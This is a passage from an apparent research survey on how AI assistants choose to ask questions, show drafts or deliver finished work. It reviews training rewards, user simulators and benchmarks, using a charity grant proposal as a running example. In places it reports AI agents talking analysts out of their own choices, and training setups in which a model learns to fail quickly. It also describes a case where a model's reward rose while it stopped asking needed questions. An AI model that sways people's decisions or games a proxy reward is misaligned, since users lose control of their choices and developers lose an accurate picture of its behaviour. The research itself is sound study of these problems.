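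Reading the output, which is what most people mean by checking it, may accomplish very little if the reader doesn't know the subject. Asking agents to check the work didn't make up for that lack of knowledge here. The designer who used two prompts had asked the agent to check, and an engineer had agents criticise one another's work. Both participants got complete notebooks, but both missed the leakage.

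Experts understood the work better than novices on average, scoring 51% against 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three gave the work to several agents, didn't look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three experts and five of the 12 novices couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although that information was in the brief.

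Ma and colleagues then gave everyone a flawed analysis to evaluate without AI. Most people caught mistakes that were visible in the wording. For example, 70% objected to leaving out employees who hadn't adopted the tool being analyzed. But nobody noticed that the text interpreted a reported correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a negative relationship. To catch that, a reader had to compare the sentence with the reported number. The charity's manager would have to do the same to notice that a proposal describes attendance as "growing strongly" when it rose from 39 children to 40.

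### Confidence and stated delegation

Participants who began with more trust in AI finished more confident in their work (a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also felt more engaged and satisfied. But their notebooks were no more complete or valid than other participants', so their confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their work.

People also misjudged how much they would delegate. Before the task, they rated how involved they usually were when working with an agent, on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the agent to full human involvement. Ma and colleagues later rated their actual involvement on the same scale. Novices had overstated theirs by about one point on average. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Three experts overstated their involvement and five understated it, so their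 errors almost cancelled out.

People who were observed to be more involved tended to understand more (a correlation of 0.73) and complete less (−0.59). What people had said beforehand was only weakly related to what they did. Four of the 20 rated themselves differently after doing the task.

Some of this mismatch may reflect the task, because people had described their normal work and most of them don't normally build models of staff departures. One data scientist, who stayed closely involved during the study, said they just look at summaries in their daily work but would start more manually with unfamiliar data. Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, which cover people's own projects, also suggest that experts are willing to delegate. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice's. Experts may get involved while working out what a task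 requires, then hand over larger pieces of work than novices would.

### What 30 minutes can show

Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They observed 20 people from one company doing one task with one agent, and several comparisons involve groups of five to seven people. Participants also rated their own expertise.

The time limit matters even more. Ma and colleagues chose a task that neither a person nor a model could complete adequately in half an hour, so participants could hardly avoid giving something up. Someone with two days could build the prototype in an hour and spend the rest of the time finding out how it worked. The study shows what people gave up under time pressure, but it doesn't show that people must always leave work less complete in order to understand it.

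The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off. Ma and colleagues marked questions about parts that a person hadn't built as not applicable, so someone who never trained a model had fewer difficult questions to get wrong than someone with a complete notebook. This can't explain why two designers scored zero, but it could account for part of the gap between 30% and 76%.

But time pressure is common at work, and agents can add to it. One participant said that when an agent generates a lot of code at once, the code is hard to understand, let alone fix. If the charity's manager opens the finished proposal 30 minutes before the foundation's deadline, the conditions will be much like those in the study.

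### Consequences for each stopping point

Other software can now do more of the searching for errors in a finished product. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested language models that look for mistakes in papers evaluating public policies. Early in 2025, the best models found around 30% of the errors. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% on a test with one error per paper. A separate checker that good might well have caught the leakage that Ma's participants missed. But it would have had no reason to flag most of the farm analyses, because either way of weighting farms is legitimate.

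The assistant could handle those choices by completing the work in more than one way. The four analytical decisions in the farm study have two options each, so an agent could run all 16 possible analyses in little extra time. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. If the report showed that the service passes the board's threshold in five of the 16, mostly when small farms count as much as large ones, the board would learn far more than it would from one confident estimate.

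Drafts carry much of the same risk, since the analysts could rewrite anything their agent produced and still kept its choices. The size of each piece of work may matter too, and Ma and colleagues recommend smaller increments with compulsory check-ins. One of their experts started with a simple model and made it more complicated only after understanding it. An assistant could similarly draft the proposal's budget first, then wait for the manager to approve the staffing assumption before writing the pages that depend on that assumption.

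An assistant can use a plan to raise a choice before any work depends on it. But if the plan names one option and gives good reasons for it, the assistant is doing what the agents did in the farm study. KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest giving the best argument for each option, or asking for the person's view first. Asking first probably isn't enough by itself, since 60% of the analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. If an assistant asks the manager to choose a programme and then argues for the other one, the manager may still switch. Nobody has yet tested whether these designs change the 86% figure.

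Readers also have to be able to understand a plan. "Create a substitute label from engagement data, then train a model on it" accurately describes label leakage, but most of Ma's novices would probably have approved it. A more useful line would be "We don't know who left, so this model can't yet predict real departures."

People who were more involved in the work tended to understand it better, which gives some support for leaving part of it to them. But they chose how involved to be, so the link may partly reflect differences between the people. One designer, however, spent the whole 30 minutes asking the agent sensible questions, produced almost nothing, and afterwards couldn't recall the details of what it had explained. A novice can't learn a profession during a task, and leaving them the hardest technical decision may lead to a worse result.

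The assistant should therefore leave a part that the person can judge. The designer couldn't have repaired the label, but could have decided whether managers should receive predictions about who will resign. The charity's manager may know nothing about statistics and still know which families have nowhere else to go. Herdagdelen and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which choices need a person's own judgement and set aside time for those choices. At the charity, the manager and a trustee could spend half an hour choosing between the club and the food bank before either opens the assistant.

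## Training a model to choose when to ask, draft or finish

The charity can leave one important choice to people, but nobody will write a rule for every request. For most tasks, the point at which the assistant stops depends on its training, and the usual training makes it likely to answer immediately.

### Why models answer at once

Developers train assistants partly by having people read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. Reinforcement learning then makes replies like the top-ranked one more common. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models seldom ask questions because the rater sees only the question, not the better answer it would have led to. Suppose the charity's assistant could either return six pages about the after-school club or ask whether the club already has funding.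 The question would look like a delay, and a rater who doesn't know about the other funder would have no reason to mark the pages down.

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) makes a similar argument, and cites evidence that raters may prefer longer, more detailed replies than users do. Language models that stand in for raters can add to the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared such models' judgements with people's and found the largest gaps on length and vagueness.

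Task benchmarks, which score only the result, have a similar effect. A coding benchmark typically runs the finished program and counts the tests it passes. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, point out that the requests in such benchmarks are deliberately complete and precise. A question can't improve the result if the request already contains everything the model needs, so a model trained on these tasks can't learn from them when asking is useful.

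*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous questions but still typically answered them more than 95% of the time, so failure to notice ambiguity is only part of the problem. It is also not enough for a model to ask more often. The untrained model in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none, mostly to offer help with something else, and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases.

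Zhang and colleagues addressed this by delaying the rating by one exchange. If a question contains the word "football", for example, simulated users who mean different sports each answer the model's clarifying question and then judge the answer they get. The label goes to the opening reply that satisfies the most users. Ties go to a direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Models trained on these labels matched users' expected answers 4% to 5% better than models trained on ordinary labels.

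### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, their method has a user simulator continue the conversation for a few turns, and scores the reply by the average value of those continuations:

value of a conversation = quality of the result + engagement − length penalty

The quality score comes from comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the amount the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1.

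One of the paper's examples shows why looking ahead matters. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply was a complete function that also changed everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked how the user wanted to split the text and handle errors. A language model that judged only the helpfulness of each reply rated the complete function higher. Both replies scored zero on software tests, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. Once the score covered two or three further turns, the question scored much higher than the function, and the conversation that began with it ended in a program that passed every test.

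Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on writing, coding and mathematics. On average, its results were 18.5% better in relative terms than those of the best untrained alternative, which was usually the same model instructed to ask questions. The scores themselves were low. In coding, for example, the share of programs that passed rose from 11% to 13%. On a separate test with both ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but the share of clear ones it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

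In a study with 201 people writing documents, users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than users of the original. But every participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether some would have preferred a finished document after the first turn.

### A price on each question

Wu's length penalty treats a short question that the user can answer at once the same as one that takes an hour of research. PPP, the method of Sun and colleagues, distinguishes between the two. It has separate rewards for productivity, proactivity and personalisation.

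Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite precise coding and research tasks as vague requests. A simulated user keeps the precise version and answers questions from it. The user also has one of 20 preferences about the exchange, such as receiving no questions.

| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Task outcome | The task's own score, up to 1 |
| Questions | +0.05 if all are easy to answer; −0.1 for each one the user can't answer; −0.5 for each one that would take extra work |
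| Preference | +0.05 if the model follows it; a penalty for each breach |

A question counts as easy if the precise request contains the answer. For the charity, "Does the club already have a funder?" would be easy, while "How did your last ten proposals score?" would require the manager to check past records. A model that solves a task after one easy question and respects the preference gets a total of 1.10, which the method caps at 1. If the question takes extra work to answer, the total falls to 0.55, even if the result is correct.

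The table shows results for a coding task in which the model had to find the functions that needed changing. All scores run from 0 to 100. The interaction score is the share of sessions that required little effort from the user.

| Model | Task outcome | Interaction | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Starting model | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| After training on task outcome alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
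| After training on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the outcome alone made the model much better at the task but worse at following preferences. The extra rewards corrected the decline in following preferences with almost no loss in task performance. The gains were smaller on a web research task. The overall average rose by 16.7 points from the starting model. The trained model also learned to distinguish vague requests from precise ones. In the coding task, it went from asking questions on 50% of vague requests to asking on 100%, and it still asked little about precise ones.

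The trained model did less well with real people than with simulated users. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 programmers for 300 sessions with three anonymous models. The trained model scored 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. But it asked more questions that took real work to answer than the other models did, although it had asked almost none of these in training. Some participants found its questions excessive or generic. Evidently, the training simulation counted some questions as easy that participants found hard to answer.

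### Ask, Draft or Commit

An assistant can predict some corrections and make them without asking the user. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, October 2026) trains a model to predict the user's reply to a draft and revise the draft before the user sees it. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for working out what other people know and want.

At each turn, the assistant writes a short plan, which the user never sees, and chooses one of three actions. Ask sends the user a clarifying question, Draft shows the user a version of the result, and Commit submits the last draft the user saw, unchanged, as the finished product. The assistant therefore can't stop at a plan or leave part of the work to the user.

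Draft sets off a hidden loop. For the charity, it might go like this:

1. The assistant writes a proposal asking for £25,000.
2. It predicts the manager's reply: "The foundation only gives up to £20,000. Could you fix the budget?"
3. A fixed set of rules reads the predicted reply and looks for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the words "wrong", "still" or "could you".
4. The rules find some, so the assistant revises the budget and predicts the reply to the new version.
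5. When the predicted reply sounds satisfied, or after three revisions, the assistant shows the manager the latest draft.

The manager never has to read or correct the £25,000 version. But the assistant can predict this reply only because the limit is in the foundation's guidance. It couldn't predict "the club already has a funder", because nothing it has read mentions one. Zeng and colleagues recognise that the assistant would be guessing in such cases and should ask instead.

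### Learning to predict the reply

To train the predictions, the method needs to know how the user would have replied to every draft, including the hidden ones. After each practice conversation, it therefore has the user simulator reply to the discarded drafts too. It then measures how probable the assistant had considered each reply:

prediction loss = −average of log(probability of each token in the user's reply)

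A token is a word or part of a word. If the model gave every token of the real reply a 10% probability, the loss would be 2.3. At 50%, it would be 0.7. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss. Zeng and colleagues use it alongside reinforcement learning and limit its influence on each update to half that of reinforcement learning.

The predictions improved. Zeng and colleagues scored the word overlap between predicted and actual replies on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 14 to 44 in coding and from about 10 to 36 in writing. Training on the reward without the prediction loss produced much smaller gains or none.

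### A small penalty that decides ties

The reinforcement learning part rewards a good result and subtracts a little for the user's effort. Effort has three components, each a fraction that can't exceed 1:

C_effort = 0.5 × (user messages ÷ maximum) + 0.1 × (user tokens ÷ allowance) + 0.4 × (assistant tokens ÷ allowance)

In coding, the maximum is six messages, and the allowances are 2,000 tokens for the user and 600 for the assistant. A conversation with three user messages totalling 200 tokens, and 300 tokens of visible text from the assistant, costs 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.46. The reward is then:

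R = R_task − 0.01 × C_effort

In coding, R_task is the share of software tests the program passes. The maximum penalty for effort therefore lowers the reward by as much as a drop of one percentage point in tests passed, which looks too small to matter.

The training algorithm, GRPO, runs a group of four conversations on the same task and compares their rewards. Each conversation's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that conversation, and a negative one makes it less likely.

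The table works this out for two invented groups. In the first group, two conversations produce programs that pass half the tests and two produce programs that pass all of them. In the second, every program passes all the tests.

| Conversation | Effort cost | Mixed group: tests passed | Mixed group: advantage | Tied group: tests passed | Tied group: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 50% | −0.86 | 100% | +1.16 |
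| B | 0.4 | 50% | −0.87 | 100% | +0.39 |
| C | 0.6 | 100% | +0.87 | 100% | −0.39 |
| D | 0.8 | 100% | +0.86 | 100% | −1.16 |

In the mixed group, the effort penalty changes the advantages by about 0.01, and the model learns to have the longer conversations because they worked. In the tied group, the rewards range only from 0.992 to 0.998, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns these small differences into full-sized advantages. The model then learns only to save effort, and conversation A affects the update more than any conversation in the mixed group does. Without the penalty, all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

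Ties are probably common, because a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. If every conversation had an 80% chance of success, all four would succeed in 41% of groups. The calculation gives the same result when all four fail, so the model then learns to fail quickly. For the charity, that could mean giving up on a difficult proposal without asking the question that might have saved it.

When Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty, the assistant showed users 15% to 61% more text, and every writing conversation ran to the six-turn limit. Scores rose by 2.5 points in mathematics, 3.4 in coding and 0.1 in writing, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

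GRPO also gives the whole conversation a single reward, so a good question in the first turn gets no more credit than a pointless one in the third. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a second model to divide the reward among the turns. If the reward for the outcome is 0.8 and the first turn has a weight of 60%, that turn receives 0.48. In one of their tutoring examples, the turn that cleared up an ambiguity soon ranked highest and stayed there.

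### What the hidden loop achieved

Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a larger Qwen model playing the user. The table gives the share of mathematics problems solved, the share of software tests passed, and the overlap between the assistant's document and a reference article, all out of 100.

| Assistant | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
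| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Hidden loop without prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Full method, pushed to vary its actions | 72.6 | 48.9 | 18.8 |

About two-thirds of the rise from 74.1% to 79.6% in mathematics came with the hidden loop and its instructions, and the remaining 1.8 points came with prediction training. That smaller gain is about the size of the statistical error, but prediction training also raised the score in the other five comparisons Zeng and colleagues made, so it probably helps.

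Prediction training also saved users some effort. With the same reward, it cut the number of user replies per conversation by 8% in coding, from 2.78 to 2.57, and by 17% in writing, from 4.69 to 3.89. The number hardly changed in mathematics.

A model trained with the full method almost stopped asking questions when the request was nearly complete. Questions made up none of its actions in mathematics, 3% in coding and 33% in writing, where the request left out most of the intended document. To test whether the model had stopped asking too soon, Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. The share of questions rose to 22%, 21% and 46%, but scores fell in all three subjects. The bonus also lowered all three scores when they repeated the test without the prediction loss and effort penalty.

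The fall was largest in mathematics, where the problem is fully stated and a question uses one of four turns. In writing, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. A bonus for unpredictability produces questions more or less at random, so the result is evidence against asking questions for their own sake, but is only weak evidence about asking better ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found a similar limit in airline and shopping tasks, where some clarification helped agents but too much was counterproductive.

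Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to ask too few questions. In one training run in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, the model stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward still rose from 0.49 before training to 0.88, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem.

### Training with simulated users

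CollabLLM, PPP and Collaborative Theory of Mind all depend on a language model to play the user, and Zeng and colleagues tested their method only with simulated users. They call a study with human users the most important next step. The hidden loop would be hard to train without a simulator, because a real manager can't be expected to comment on three discarded drafts for every draft they receive. The loop's rules for recognising dissatisfaction also come from phrases that simulators used, so they might miss the dissatisfaction of a real manager who responds politely to a proposal for the wrong programme.

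The most common way to build a user simulator is to tell an ordinary assistant to act as a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether training with such a simulator produces assistants that work better with real people, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that people had sent to chatbots.

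Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement, comparing replies from two assistants at each turn and choosing the one they preferred. They chose the assistant trained with the role-playing model over the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator over the untrained one 58% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time.

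Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained assistant won against the untrained one.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55% |
| Role-play with assigned personalities | 61% |
| The same, with a newer and larger model | 63% |
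| Trained on real messages | 68% |
| The same, with a larger model | 75% |

Making the role-play more varied helped, but using a larger model to play the user brought no significant further gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Simulated users tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with cooperative users does worse when somebody behaves differently. The assistant trained with basic role-play scored 88.5 out of 100 with the simulator it was trained on, but 72.9 with a more realistic one. An assistant trained with the more realistic simulator scored 82.5 on it.

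Realistic simulators had the greatest advantage in creative writing and role-playing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues think this is because success in mathematics and coding depends mostly on solving the problem. The charity's proposal is closer to the writing tasks, so a poor simulator would probably matter more for it than for the tests where Zeng and colleagues' method showed the clearest gains. However, the 58% doesn't show which assistant led to the better document, because participants compared one reply with another at each turn. Zhang and colleagues blame this kind of judgement for discouraging questions.

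Training with a role-playing simulator can still make a model more useful to real people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated user a detailed description of a picture, removed up to 15 details from the request, and rewarded the assistant for recovering them through questions. They then tested the assistant with 76 people who each tried to reproduce several pictures. The trained assistant got significantly closer to the target than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time.

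The task may explain the difference from Suh's result. Pranav M R and colleagues' assistant had to learn which missing details were worth asking about, and that depends more on the pictures than on the user's manner. Their human study also didn't test whether the assistant could choose when to stop, because it asked a question every turn until the person chose to stop. In simulations where the assistant made that choice, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing information than when it had to ask one question per detail.

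The simulated users in PPP and Collaborative Theory of Mind also have the full specification from the start, so a draft can reveal the assistant's mistakes but can't help the user discover what they want. Giving the simulated users a more realistic manner wouldn't fix this. People who favour drafts count that discovery among the main benefits of drafts. A model trained this way would have no reason to show a rough proposal just to find out how the manager feels about it.

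### What the rewards leave out

A reward serves the same purpose as the utilities in Horvitz's rule for acting or asking, and anything left out of it is given no weight. In all three methods, the reward leaves out what the person understands at the end and what they can later do without the assistant. Two conversations that produce the same proposal with the same effort earn the same reward, even if the manager can explain the proposal after only one of them.

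Clarifying questions can even make people worse at checking an assistant's answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of their stated requirements, for example by proposing a two-week delivery when the lock had to be in place within one week.

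| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, since the answers they received fitted their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of the answers with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Being asked about installation seems to have reassured them that the assistant had got the installation right.

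A good task score would expose such faults in training. In ordinary use nobody has a reference answer, and a developer who tracked satisfaction and the number of replies would count the questions as an improvement. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement the wider risk that too much emphasis on efficiency "may reduce user agency or create over-reliance".

A reward could include understanding by adding a third term:

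R = R_task − 0.01 × C_effort + 0.01 × U

Here U might be the share of questions about the work that the person can answer without the assistant. Because its weight is so small, U would hardly affect a group in which some proposals were much better than others. In a tied group, it would favour the conversation that left the manager better informed. The charity would rarely have to accept a worse proposal so that the manager could learn more.

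The same arithmetic would magnify mistakes in measuring U. In a five-question quiz, one lucky guess would raise U by 0.2 and the reward by 0.002, which is the gap between neighbouring conversations in the tied group above. The model could therefore learn from lucky guesses. Developers would need a longer quiz, or many people's results on similar conversations.

They would also need real people, at least some of the time. A language model playing the manager can write a grant proposal whatever the assistant does, and a year of delegating won't weaken that ability. Suh and colleagues cite work that trains AI tutors with language models acting as students, but a simulated student's learning may be as unrealistic as a simulated user's writing. One alternative is to test a sample of real users, train a second model to predict their results from the conversation, and use its predictions as U. The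 assistant might then learn to coach people for the quiz, or to choose simpler proposals because they are easier to explain.

Later skill is even harder to reward, because the evidence arrives months after the conversation and depends on everything else the person did in between. A more practical step would be to treat the purpose of the task as one of PPP's preferences. If a simulated user says that a new deputy has to learn to write proposals, the reward could include a penalty for each section the assistant completes without leaving the deputy anything to try. The penalty wouldn't apply if the user just wants the money. This would teach the model to act on a stated purpose without giving lessons to people who don't want them.

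Deferral needs a different change. Developers could give the same vague request to several simulated managers, some of whom would choose the club on reflection and some the food bank. An assistant that always argued for the club would fail some of them. But this works only if the simulated managers can be talked out of their views as easily as real people can. Most of the farm analysts who had taken a position gave it up when their agent disagreed. If the simulated managers never changed their minds, a persuasive assistant would look harmless.

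## Measuring whether the assistant stopped in the right place

Two assistants can help produce the same document but leave their users with a different understanding of it, and scoring only the document would give both assistants the same mark. Suppose two charities send a foundation identical six-page proposals, and a grants officer phones both managers to ask why the budget includes no cover for staff holidays. One manager explains that volunteers run the sessions in August, a point the assistant had raised in its plan. The other manager received a finished proposal and has to ask the assistant.

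### How the value of an exchange grows with effort

*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A data scientist asks an agent to analyse a survey of coffee drinkers and gets a full report with charts and hundreds of lines of code. The report is based on wrong assumptions, but it is so hard to take in that the data scientist neither notices them nor thinks of useful follow-up questions. The paper is also known as *Completion ≠ Collaboration* and appeared in 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

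They propose plotting the value of an exchange against the effort the user has put in, and taking three measurements from the curve:

- Overall utility is the highest value the exchange reaches at any point.
- Refinement gain is that highest value minus the value of the first version.
- Usability drop is what an impatient user loses by leaving after a set number of rounds without progress.

For example, a grant proposal might score 60 in each of the first three rounds, 80 in the fourth and 70 in the fifth. Its overall utility is 80 and its refinement gain is 20. A manager who gives up after two rounds without progress ends up with a draft that scores 60 instead of the final 70, a drop of 10.

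Shen and colleagues tried this on travel planning, with GPT-4o simulating the traveller. They scored each itinerary on common sense and on how well it met the traveller's requirements. The table shows each model's scores, from 0 to 100, when it worked alone and when it worked with the simulated traveller.

| Model | Alone | First version | Last version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
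| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 53.4 |

Scores levelled off after about five rounds. When the agent was given an added step to consider whether to involve the traveller, the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best version rose to 68.7. The step barely changed the score for Claude Sonnet 4's best version but increased the usability drop from 13.8 points to 23.2, so an impatient traveller would have been worse off.

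Scoring agents on their best version overstates how much they improve. GPT-4o's last itinerary was slightly worse than its first, yet its refinement gain was 2.4 points, because the best score so far can't fall as the conversation goes on. A real traveller wouldn't know which round had produced the best itinerary.

Shen and colleagues want value to include what the user learns, but the experiment measured value by the itinerary's score and effort by the number of rounds. If a traveller had learned why the agent left out a famous museum, that would not have counted towards value.

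### Six behaviours that support agency

Another approach is to look for behaviour that ought to help the person. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six such behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. The scores are averages across all the models.

| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for the most important missing information | 24.2% |
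| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual preference instead of arguing against it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a decision such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

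"Defer" here means that the assistant leaves the decision to the person, which is the opposite of a person deferring to the assistant.

OpenAI's o3 model graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault, to a minimum of zero. In a test of whether models encourage learning, a student asked for help understanding a statistics problem without having it explained directly. A reply would lose 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for giving a method that left the student nothing to think about, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. One model explained everything and scored zero, while another suggested a small experiment with made-up data and scored 10.

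The newest models, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% on asking questions, while 12 older models scored under 10%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's, but they had the lowest average of any developer tested on respecting unusual preferences, at 25.1%. On encouraging learning, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62.0% and GPT-5 scored 42.9%.

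These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can choose its stopping point, because the right behaviour is the same for every request in a category. All 500 requests in the first category leave out something crucial, so a model that always asked a good question would get full marks, even if it would also ask one before correcting a typo. Each test also ends after one reply. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

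*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers some of the same topics with longer conversations. It scored ten leading models on 809 measures, using simulated conversations of six turns. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour. In one scenario, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course presses the assistant to decide, then mentions that enrolment is about to close. The simulated users try to provoke failures, so the percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

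ImpactBench counts it as harmful when an assistant completes a student's task without teaching the student anything. That makes sense for a student, but someone has to decide whether the same standard applies to a manager who only needs the money.

### A model as the judge of collaboration

All these tests use language models as judges, which works well when the answer is easy to check. In *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace projects, a model's verdicts on task results matched human ones 95.8% of the time. For ImpactBench, a majority of the experts reviewing a conversation agreed with the model's verdict in 83.3% of cases. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people score 900 replies and found only moderate agreement between o3 and the average human score (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Individual people agreed even less with the average of the others (0.32), so the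 task is hard partly because people disagree about what supports agency.

*CollabBench* (2026) tests how well an assistant works with a partner in two games, searching a virtual house for objects and cooking onion soup in a shared kitchen. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays partners with different personalities, such as an anxious one who keeps asking for reassurance. The benchmark measures efficiency by steps taken or points scored. DeepSeek-V3.1 then judges the assistant's helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy.

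DeepSeek-V3.1 acts as both partner and judge, and is also one of the models under test. As judge, it might favour behaviour like its own, though the results show no clear sign of this. It gave GPT-5.2 better marks than itself for manner in the household game, and mostly worse ones in the kitchen. Its marks also correlated fairly well with human marks (0.74 to 0.77), but this check covered only five types of partner in five household tasks. For a much smaller judge, the correlation on helpfulness was only 0.28.

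The researchers then trained a small model with and without a reward for how it treated its partner. Without that reward, it finished the household tasks in about 58 steps instead of 72, but it almost stopped sending messages. Fifteen people who played with both versions rated the slower one higher and described the faster one as efficient but cold. A developer who looked only at the number of steps would have chosen the version people liked less.

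The judge used in this training also read the assistant's private reasoning, which no human partner could see. An assistant could score well on helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy by cheerfully doing everything itself, leaving the partner no better at the task.

Models are much worse at judging real working sessions. For *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals working with AI agents on their own projects, and the professionals rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. More than half of the ratings were 5. Models then guessed the ratings from the recordings, and none had a smaller average error than always guessing 5 would give. The correlation with the real ratings was 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, which saw only about half the material, 0.14 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's average guess was 4.83 for work rated 1 and 4.95 for work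 rated 5.

Developers could instead measure how much of an agent's output people use, modify or reject. The professionals used 65.9% of it unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. But high adoption doesn't prove that people checked the output carefully, since the farm analysts usually adopted choices picked by coin flip.

Satisfaction is no better as a guide to understanding, and it may barely change with where the assistant stops. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) tested several changes to a coding agent in live use by 15,000 people. Showing users the agent's plan helped, but it changed satisfaction by less than 3%.

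### A study of plans, drafts and finished products

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting agency on several dimensions instead of as one score. It also recommends comparing people who get different kinds of support, such as direct execution, execution after confirmation, and coaching. Researchers could similarly compare people who get a draft, a plan or a finished product.

They would recruit people who work for charities and give each one the same pack of documents: a foundation's guidance, a charity's annual report, its accounts and its staff rota. Everyone has to submit a grant proposal and earns a bonus if it is good, so there is a reason to check it. The researchers assign people at random to four groups:

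1. The plan group sees a ten-line plan and can change it. The assistant then writes the proposal, which they can revise.
2. The draft group gets full text with gaps and comments, and completes it.
3. The finished-product group gets a proposal presented as ready to send, and can change anything.
4. The comparison group writes the proposal without AI.

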